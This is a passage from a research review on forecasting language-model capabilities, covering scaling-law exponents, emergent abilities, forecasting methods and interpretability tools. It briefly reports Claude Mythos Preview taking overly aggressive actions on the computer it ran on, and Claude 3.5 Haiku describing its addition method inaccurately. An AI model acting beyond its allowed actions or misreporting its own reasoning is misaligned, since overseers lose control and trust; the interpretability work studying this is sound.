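So loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none, but the data still affect the exponent. In the last four rows, the vocabulary and basic model design are the same, yet the exponent for model size halves as the text becomes more complex. The values are approximate because they shifted with the range of model sizes and data included in each fit.

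The cause of the power law in the random walks is unknown. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop in a model's internal states during training even when the data contain none.

### Fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that today's language models all share the same exponents. In their formula

L = E + A/D^(1/3) + B/m + C/h

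Here *m* is the width and *h* is the number of layers. A, B and C depend on the text and on details of the design, but the exponents do not, a property physicists call "universality". The width term comes from superposition. The depth term is based on evidence that many layers make similar small corrections, so their errors average out as layers are added.

A transformer of width m and depth h has about N = 12m²h parameters. If developers increase width and depth in proportion, the width and depth terms of the loss both fall as N^(−1/3). If they also increase parameters and data in proportion, as Hoffmann's team recommended, the avoidable loss falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute. A hundredfold increase in compute then cuts the avoidable loss by 54%, close to the halving that Hoffmann's constants give.

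The data exponent of one third comes from *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A language model's last step, called softmax, turns scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. To give one token a probability close to 1, the model has to score it much higher than the others. Suppose the scores are already in the right proportions, and only their overall scale, *s*, still has to grow.

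1. Most of the remaining loss comes from cases where the top two scores are close. These become rarer as *s* grows, and the loss falls as 1/s.
2. Training increases *s* at a rate set by the slope of the loss curve, which is proportional to 1/s².
3. If *s* grows at a rate of 1/s², then s³ grows steadily with time, and *s* grows as the cube root of time.
4. The loss therefore falls as one over the cube root of time.

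When a model trains on each piece of text only once, training time is proportional to the amount of text, so the same exponent applies to data. The argument requires only a peaked target, in which one or a few tokens are much more likely than the rest. It holds while *s* is large but well below the scale that would match the text.

Liu and Gore tested the formula on eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, evaluated on web text from FineWeb, and on published runs from the Chinchilla and Farseer model families. The formula fitted all three sets after they excluded some runs with too little training. Most of these fits fixed the exponents at their predicted values, so they show that those values can fit the data, but not that other values would fail. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four of the Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37.

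The original argument assumed plain gradient descent, but developers mostly use Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) compared seven training algorithms on a one-layer model with 128 possible outputs. Loss during a single run with Adam did not follow the one-third law. But when they tuned the settings for each amount of data, the best achievable loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 under both Adam and plain gradient descent. The law therefore holds for Adam's best achievable loss in this toy model, but they did not train any full language models.

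The results of Cagnetta's team are harder to reconcile with the one-third law, since their exponents of 0.141 and 0.185 are well below one third. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories are right at different stages of training. In their account, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens early on, and the statistics of the text determine the exponent. Later the predictions become concentrated on a few tokens, and the one-third law applies. This is plausible, but unless someone can predict when the change should happen, it could be used to explain away any exponent that doesn't fit.

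The random walks are not evidence against the one-third law, because each point has about 13 equally likely successors and the target is not peaked. The change in the size exponent between simple and realistic text is a bigger problem for the law, though Liu and Gore could reply that two-layer models are too small to show the final pattern. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) also links the effect of width to the data. In its simplified model, which predicts each token from the one before it, the effect of width on loss depends partly on how steeply token frequencies fall from common to rare. The predictions closely matched experiments on the text collections WikiText2 and OpenWebText.

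### What a forecaster could use

Cagnetta's theory gives forecasters the most specific prediction of when the loss curve will bend. In WikiText, correlations between tokens weaken at a different rate beyond a distance of about 32 tokens. The exponent should change once a model has enough training text to use words that far back. The loss should also stop improving as expected when n*, the distance over which the model can use earlier words, approaches the longest passage it can read. Researchers could check both predictions by measuring the text before training the models.

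The other theories also imply bends, but they depend on quantities that are hard to measure:

- In the theory of data dimension, the largest model that still follows the power law grows exponentially with *d*, and the standard method of estimating *d* becomes unreliable above about 20.
- If a model's width came close to the number of concepts it needed, the concepts would no longer have to overlap, and the loss from interference could fall much faster than 1/m. Nobody knows how many concepts there are.
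- The one-third law should end when a model's scores are nearly as large as the text requires, after which the loss should approach its floor faster. For real text, the required size is unknown.
- The curve for skills would bend if the frequencies of rare skills stopped following the power law, but there is no list of skills to check.

Of these theories, only the theory of skills makes predictions about particular abilities. In this theory, a model learns a skill after encountering it τ times, so a skill needed for one token in *x* should appear after about τ × *x* training tokens. If models learned a skill needed once in a million tokens after 100 billion training tokens, they should learn one needed once in 100 million after 10 trillion. Michaud and colleagues suggested forecasting abilities this way, but someone would have to estimate how often text requires a skill such as finding a flaw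 in a proof. The theory also doesn't account for the possibility that one skill builds on another, and like the scaling laws, it covers only pretraining.

An experiment could decide whether the data exponent is fixed. Researchers would train the same model design on several kinds of text with peaked targets but different values of γ/(2β). They would have to continue training well after the predictions became peaked, or Liu and Gore could say that the models had not yet reached the later stage. A hundredfold increase in text should cut the data penalty by 78% if the exponent is one third, but by only 57% if it is 0.185 and 48% if it is 0.141. These differences should be easy to see if the floor is known. Artificial languages would help, because researchers can control β and γ separately in some of them and can design others with an exactly known floor.

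If every curve settled at an exponent of one third, forecasters could stop estimating the exponent from small runs, and fewer curves would fit the same points. If the exponents instead followed γ/(2β), forecasters would need to measure each new mixture of training text before extending its curve.

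## Whether new abilities arrive suddenly, and whether they can be foreseen

A forecaster who knew the exact loss of the next model would still have to work out what new things it could do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The paper collects dozens of cases from published results. On MMLU, for example, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

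Whether an ability arrives suddenly and whether anyone can foresee it are separate questions, although people usually take "emergence" to mean both sudden and unforeseeable. Water freezes suddenly at a known temperature, and a gradual improvement can surprise people who weren't measuring it. Most of the early debate was about whether abilities arrive suddenly, but forecasters care mainly about whether they are predictable.

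### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, a ten-token answer might earn credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

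| Accuracy per token | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves at a fairly even pace, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. The effect is stronger for longer answers. To get half its answers entirely right, a model needs 93% accuracy per token if the answers have ten tokens, and 99.3% if they have a hundred.

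Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gives a perfect answer 0.6% of the time will, more often than not, score zero on a test of 100 questions. On 10,000 questions it would get about 60 right, and researchers could see that it was starting to learn.

Schaeffer's team found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which give no credit for near misses. When they re-scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jumps became gradual gains. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

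The same reasoning helps explain GPT-3's results on three-digit addition, where accuracy jumped from under 1% to 8% and then 80% as the models grew. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, accuracy on each digit rose from under 22% to 43% and then 93%. That rise is fairly steady when plotted against the logarithm of model size.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reply in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that in many practical and policy settings, the measure that matters is all-or-nothing. Nine correct digits of a ten-digit account number are useless, and a program with one wrong line may not run. For someone worried about whether a model can break into a computer network, the ability arrives suddenly, even if the model has been improving steadily at each step of the task.

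Tracking the steps would still give some warning, but only if someone can define partial success. A failed mathematical proof, for example, may share most of its words with a correct one yet contain no useful idea.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Partial credit does not solve the problem for multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), by a team that included Schaeffer, traces how researchers get from loss to a published score. For each question they:

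1. take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next (this is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed);
2. turn the logarithm back into a probability;
3. divide it by the total probability of all the listed answers, which gives the right answer's share;
4. award a point if the right answer has the largest share.

For each question, the team measured how closely the result of each step followed training compute in five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. One of the twelve benchmarks was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. On about 90% of its questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Step 2 doesn't change the correlation, because it leaves the models in the same order. After step 3, only about 40% of the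 questions still had a correlation that high, and step 4 weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

The link weakens at step 3 because that step also takes the wrong answers into account. Larger models tend to give more probability to both the right answer and the wrong ones, presumably because they have learned what an answer to such a question looks like. Even when the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

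Averaging over many questions does not cancel this variation. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the score only if one of them overtakes the right answer or falls behind it, so the increases and decreases need not balance. The Brier score did not help either. It gives partial credit according to the model's confidence, and the 2023 paper had used it to make jumps disappear. But it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, so it can be smooth and still hard to predict from compute. A reliable forecast might need a separate curve for every wrong answer to every question, which the team did not attempt.

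### Evidence on whether the jumps are real

Some jumps still appear when the scoring rule changes. Snell's team plotted the probability of the right answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise. Du, Zeng and colleagues had reported something similar in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by loss instead of size and found that models with equal loss scored about the same, regardless of size. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. This was also true on MMLU when answers received partial credit.

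Scaling laws predict loss, so a loss threshold would be convenient for forecasting, but the threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokens that Du's team used. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on evidence that models with equal loss have equal ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, and warns that changing the data breaks this correspondence. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in ability. Developers often change their data between models, so a threshold measured on one generation may be wrong for the next.

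A flat average can also hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grew, they at first got better at the easy questions and worse at the hard ones. Then both trends reversed and still offset each other. The average rose sharply only when the models began improving on the easy questions again. A larger model may do worse for a while because it has learned just enough to choose a plausible wrong answer. If opposite trends are keeping the average flat, a forecaster can look for warning signs of a jump by plotting easy and hard questions separately.

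Chance also affects when an ability appears. A training run starts from random parameters, set by a number called the seed, and because large runs are expensive, researchers usually train each size only once. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models many times with different seeds. At some sizes, some runs mastered a task while the rest failed at it, forming two distinct groups, and the share of successful runs changed gradually with size. A researcher with one run per size would see a jump wherever a run first happened to succeed. In such cases the sensible forecast is a probability, because nobody could predict which run will succeed without knowing its seed, even with a perfect theory.

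Many of the original charts also had too few points to tell a steep slope from a step. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked again at four tasks that Wei's team had labelled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. With 77 models instead of a handful, the scores followed smooth S-shaped curves.

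Most reported jumps in ability are probably steep but continuous gains that look sudden because researchers used strict scoring and tested few models. Some real jumps may still exist, since researchers have seen small networks change abruptly during training. The flat part of the curve is a bigger problem for forecasters, because there is no trend to extrapolate while every model scores no better than chance.

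### Extrapolating from partial success

Prediction is easiest when small models already succeed some of the time. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability is the best example. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the company recorded the prediction before training finished. The forecast concerned the pass rate, the share of attempts in which a model solves a given problem:

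−(average of ln pass rate) = αC^−k

C is compute, and α and k are fitted constants. Because of the logarithm, going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counts as much as going from one in 100 to one in ten, so the formula captures progress that wouldn't show up in an ordinary score. OpenAI divided the HumanEval problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The company left out the 15 hardest problems. The method requires small models to solve each problem at least once in a large number of attempts, so it can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that no other model has solved.

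OpenAI also reported a case in which extrapolation would have failed. In a task called hindsight neglect, the model reads about a bet and has to judge whether it was wise given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried a similar formula on twelve benchmarks. They worked at Apple and trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters. If Q is the score, rescaled where necessary so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1, their law is

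−ln Q = A/C^α

Here A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. With α at 0.2, for example, a score of 1% would rise to 5%, 16% and 31% after successive tenfold increases in compute. The score rises slowly at first and then rapidly, but the curve has no break.

Krajewski's team fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2 percentage points, or 4.7% of the score, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. They also compared this direct method with the usual two-stage one, which predicts the loss on the answers from compute and then the score from that loss. Although the two-stage curves often fitted the existing data well, their forecasts had relative errors of more than 6%, against 2% for the direct law in the same comparison, because errors in the two stages compounded.

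Two conditions helped produce these results. The team excluded any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were too noisy, and it used the same training recipe throughout. Models it trained only on C4, a collection of general web text, stayed at chance on programming and mathematics.

Simple fits often fail in less tidy conditions. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study, also led by Lourie, which found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Apple's law may well be right for the benchmarks it covers, but a forecaster can't assume that a new task will scale reliably.

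Part of the unreliability comes from careless small experiments. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, varying settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, the scaling law for loss was not visible. With 64 it was rough, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 8% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28% at 134 million.

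The losses of thoroughly tuned models with up to 34 million parameters predicted the loss of one with 268 million, which takes about 60 times as much compute to train. Beyond that, the forecasts became unreliable. Repeated fits of the law, each using a different sample of 128 runs per size, agreed near the data but spread apart further out because each implied a different floor for the loss. A forecast of task performance built on such a curve has this uncertainty as well as its own error.

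### Predicting the rest of a training run

Another approach is to predict the rest of a training run from its first part. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* does this with a small neural network instead of a formula. The network's inputs are a model's benchmark scores so far and the probabilities it gives to individual words in a sample of text. The researchers trained the network on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, then tested it on predicting the last 80% of new runs from the first 20%.

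The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, the standard S-shaped fit, even though the researchers gave the logistic curves the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. The network also did well on tasks it had not seen in training and on models with up to 12 billion parameters. About 90% of its advantage came from learning how scores usually develop, and the rest from the word probabilities. Its 80% prediction ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

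An error of 2 points is less impressive than it sounds, because the scores of small models don't vary much. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training runs would have given an error of only 3.9 points. The tasks were also limited to classification, in which the model picks from a fixed set of answers instead of writing its own.

Patel and colleagues look for a signal that appears before a model can solve a problem. Such a model may still recognise a good solution, so they give it one written by a person or a stronger model and record how well it predicts each token. One measure is how often the solution's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. They compute 80 such measures and use the one that extrapolates best in the early part of the run.

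They tested the method on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. From its first 80,000 training steps, they predicted its accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for a forecast from compute. No single measure was best on every benchmark. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the new method was almost exact. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it was off by 7 points, while the forecast from compute was almost perfect.

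For hard reasoning tests, such as competition mathematics and olympiad programming, the team forecast only the measures themselves. These followed smooth curves up to about four times the training used to fit the curves. This is promising because forecasters need a measure that improves while the score is still zero. But to forecast success from it, they also need to know what value the measure reaches when a model starts solving problems, which is hard to know for a task that no model has solved.

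### Learning from published models

Training a series of models is expensive, so some researchers study the hundreds that others have already released. Model families differ in how much ability they gain from the same compute, which makes their scores hard to combine on a single chart of compute against performance. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with a measure of general ability. They took each model's scores on eight common benchmarks and found the weighted combinations that captured most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the main one alone for nearly 80%. Within each family, a model's score on the main combination rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

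They fitted curves to the weaker models and predicted the stronger ones. On the four tasks from Wei's list, the typical error was 6 to 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 when they used compute instead. They also used weaker models to predict how well the best ones, including GPT-4, would work as agents, taking actions over many rounds. These predictions were within about 1.5 points on one benchmark and 6 on another. The formulas they published in May 2024 held up well on 20 newer models released by September, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

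This is strong evidence that abilities develop together, but developers and governments need forecasts made before a model exists. Ruan's team predicted a model's score on one task from its scores on others, which are available only after the model is built. A forecaster could first predict the general measure from compute, but this would add another source of error.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how well the best models do with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used data from thousands of models, including ones that developers had trained further after pretraining, to estimate the score that only 2% of models exceed at each amount of compute. They then checked whether this limit, when estimated from models released in one period, still held for models released in the next.

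The limit held on four of six benchmarks, where the share of models below it was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Mathematics was the main exception. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark rose from 3% in 2022, when the data begin, to 94% in 2026, when they end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. The size at which an ability "emerges" therefore changes over time. A forecaster who had plotted mathematics scores against size in 2022 would have concluded that a 13-billion-parameter model was far too small to do well on the hardest problems.

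Zhang's team tested its limits only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered, so the results show how long a relation between compute and scores holds, but not whether it extends to larger models.

### Forecasting a first success

Only Snell's method was designed for tasks on which no available model yet does better than chance. It relies on fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in their prompt, and they start earlier still when trained on more examples. Fine-tuning a weak model therefore gives a preview of what a stronger model can do without it.

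The team describes a score with a flat line that turns upwards:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is how steeply the score rises, and E is the loss at which it starts to rise. With D fine-tuning examples, E follows

E = k(ln D)^a + c

where k, a and c are fitted constants. The researchers fine-tune weak models on different numbers of examples, fit the curve and extend it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is the loss at which ordinary models should begin to succeed.

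They tested this on existing models, using only the weaker ones to forecast the stronger ones. From versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, they predicted the loss at which models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would start to succeed. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true value. They then removed the most advanced of the weak models to see how early the forecast could be made. It worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

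A tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous because, with Hoffmann's constants, it corresponds to about a fivefold difference in compute at around 10²² operations. A forecast could therefore count as successful even if its error, measured in compute, was larger than the increase in compute it was forecasting across. Many of the forecasts were much closer than 0.1 nats.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Largest compute gap tested | Error |
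|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 | Small models that sometimes solve each problem | 1,000 times | Small for most difficulty groups |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Smaller models that already beat guessing | 6.7 times | 2.0 points |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | The first fifth of the same training run | 5 times | 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues | An early part of the same run, and written solutions | 18 times | 2.4 points |
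| Ruan and colleagues | The new model's scores on other benchmarks | None before training | 6 to 11 points on four "emergent" tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Thousands of published models | None beyond the range already covered | Limit within 2 points on four of six benchmarks |
| Snell and colleagues | Weak models, and examples for fine-tuning | 4.3 times | Within 0.1 nats of the starting point |

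The errors are not directly comparable because the tasks and models differ, but the gaps in compute show how much the starting point matters. OpenAI could predict performance at a thousand times the compute because its small models already solved some problems. When all the smaller models performed at chance, the longest demonstrated forecast reached only 4.3 times the compute. If compute grew tenfold a year, a thousandfold range would give three years' warning, and a 4.3-fold range would give less than eight months'.

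None of these methods has correctly predicted when models would first succeed at a task that every model was still failing. Snell's team made the closest attempt, using APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. The team predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the prediction assumes larger models trained on the same data, and Meta trained its next generation on different data. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent.

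ARC-AGI-3 would have been a good test of forecasting, since the best score in the standard setup rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months. None of these papers forecast that rise. Outsiders could hardly have used Snell's method to forecast it, because the method requires a series of partly trained models and their losses, which companies rarely release for their leading models.

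## What has been found inside trained models

The forecasting methods described so far use only a model's outputs, such as its answers or the probabilities it assigns to words. Interpretability researchers also study the numbers a model computes to produce those outputs. If some of these numbers changed before an ability appeared, a forecaster could track the change while every test score was still at chance.

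### Ways of looking inside

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called activations. Anyone who runs an open model can record them, but working out what they represent is hard.

The simplest tool is a probe. To build one for cats, researchers average a model's activations over many texts about cats and subtract the average for other texts. The result is a direction, and they can measure how far the activations for any new text point that way. A high reading suggests that information about cats is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have picked up something that merely accompanied cats in the examples, such as a chatty style. According to an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a model may represent cats as pets and cats as metaphors differently, in which case the probe finds only the kinds its builders included.

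Sparse autoencoders look for concepts that nobody has chosen in advance. Because models store concepts as overlapping directions, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations *h* as a much longer list of numbers *f*, called features, nearly all of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild *h* from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

|h − rebuilt h|² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the features)

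The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

These labels can be wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and different teams studying the same model found different features. Even an accurate label doesn't show how a feature affects the model's behavior. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, features for security risks and unsafe code were active as the model took overly aggressive actions on the computer it was running on. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, so they had apparently helped restrain it.

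Circuit tracing connects features into a sequence of steps. Researchers replace parts of the model with an approximate copy built from features, then calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones and to the output. They check the result by suppressing or boosting a feature in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Where the copy differs from the model, the traced steps may describe a computation the model doesn't perform.

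An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Some are trained on questions whose answers researchers already know. Their answers can depend on how a question is phrased, and they sometimes confidently make things up. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed the need for known answers by training two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Both are trained to make the recovered activation as close as possible to the original. After training, the pairs recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

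This training doesn't require the text to be true, and the descriptions often mention details that were never in the model's input. When the model was given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The descriptions were more reliable about broad themes than about details, and more reliable when a claim recurred over several neighbouring tokens. The method is most convincing when other evidence confirms it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any. That led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

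The Jacobian lens measures which internal directions push a model towards saying a particular word, now or later. For each layer, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, calculates

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here *h* is the activation at that layer, and h_final is the activation at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in *h* would alter h_final. Averaging over a thousand prompts removes most of what is specific to a single prompt. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words.

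Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the list partway through the layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This kind of intervention is much stronger evidence than the list because it shows that the model uses the pattern.

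The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy derivatives from some tokens corrupt the average, and proposed a corrected version. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that an older and simpler method already reveals much of the same structure. If so, the lens is less of an advance than it seems, but the result of swapping "spider" for "ant" is unaffected.

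### Induction heads

Induction heads are one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models. An attention head is a component of a layer that copies information from selected earlier tokens to the current position. An induction head uses this to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a story has mentioned "Amina Okafor", each name is one token, and the model has just read "Amina" again. The induction head finds the token that followed "Amina" earlier and makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next.

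1. In an earlier layer, another head has given every token a record of the token before it. The position of "Okafor" therefore carries the information "preceded by Amina".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, looks for a position whose record matches the current token, and finds "Okafor".
3. It copies "Okafor" from that position and raises its probability of coming next.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. This is a simple rule about variables, the kind that Marcus's small network failed to learn when he trained it to copy binary numbers.

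Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this benefit rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed at the same time. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the jump, because an induction head works in two steps, and the second depends on the first and needs a later layer. After the researchers changed the design so that one layer could do both steps, one-layer models made the jump too.

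In small models, removing the heads removed most of the benefit from earlier text. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the heads formed at the same time as the benefit grew. The benefit settled at about 0.4 nats in both small and large models, so the formation of these heads doesn't explain why GPT-3 could learn practical tasks from a few examples when its much smaller predecessor mostly could not.

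### How a small network learned to add

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer network that learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 60 plus 70 is 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. The network trained repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers tested it on the rest. It soon got the training sums right but did badly on the others, as it would if it had memorised the answers. Thousands of training steps later, it suddenly began to solve the test sums as well. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

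The researchers then took the finished network apart and found that it used trigonometry:

1. It turns each number *a* into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number *k* sets how far round the circle the point moves when *a* increases by one.
2. It combines the coordinates of *a* and *b* to get those of their sum, using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

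sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if *c* is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It adds up the results for five values of *k* and favours the answer with the highest total.

A single value of *k* would not separate the answers well. With *k* at 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. The network used five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores 1.4.

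Once the researchers knew the method, they could track it through training. They calculated how well the network would do if its output depended only on those five values of *k*, and how well it would do on the training sums without them.

| Training steps | Loss on training and test sums | Internal measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls on the training sums, stays high on the test sums | The network relies on memorised answers |
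| 1,400 to 9,400 | Changes little on either | The trigonometric method improves, and the network depends on it more and more |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly on the test sums | The network loses its memorised answers |

For about 8,000 steps, the internal measures changed steadily while the test results showed almost no sign of the improvement to come. During this time, the model was developing the trigonometric method alongside its memorised answers. Training penalised large parameters, and the trigonometric method needs smaller ones than a table of memorised sums, so the penalty eventually removed the table.

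This is the clearest case of a mechanism giving early warning, but the warning was identified only in retrospect. Nanda's team had to analyze the finished network before it could define its measures, and even then it could not predict when the jump would come. A network that starts from different random parameters may use different values of *k*, which researchers would have to find before they could apply the measures.

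Large models are also harder to monitor in this way. The small network had one task and was trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times, which produced a long period of memorisation. A language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, and it learns an enormous number of things at once. An ability such as finding a flaw in a proof probably depends on many mechanisms that nobody has identified. Even for the small network, the warning applied only to later steps of the same training run, not to a larger model.

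In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar mechanism in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation. But the study examined finished models, so it could not have predicted the ability before it appeared.

### General procedures and rules of thumb

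A model that has learned a general procedure should keep working on new and harder cases, but one that relies on a collection of rules of thumb may do equally well on familiar cases and then fail without warning. Benchmark scores often can't distinguish the two, so evidence from inside the model could help forecasters.

The way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers shows signs of both memorisation and a more general method. Lindsey's team traced how it added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the sum at about 92, while another calculated the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which didn't match its actual computation. The path for the last digit resembles a memorised table, but the model also used it for other tasks, such as working out the year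 of a journal volume in a citation.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that several open models, including Llama 3, do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each important neuron responded to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or a number with a certain last digit, and raised the probability of the answers that fitted, but none did the whole sum. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a particular sum damaged the answer more than switching off the same number of other important neurons.

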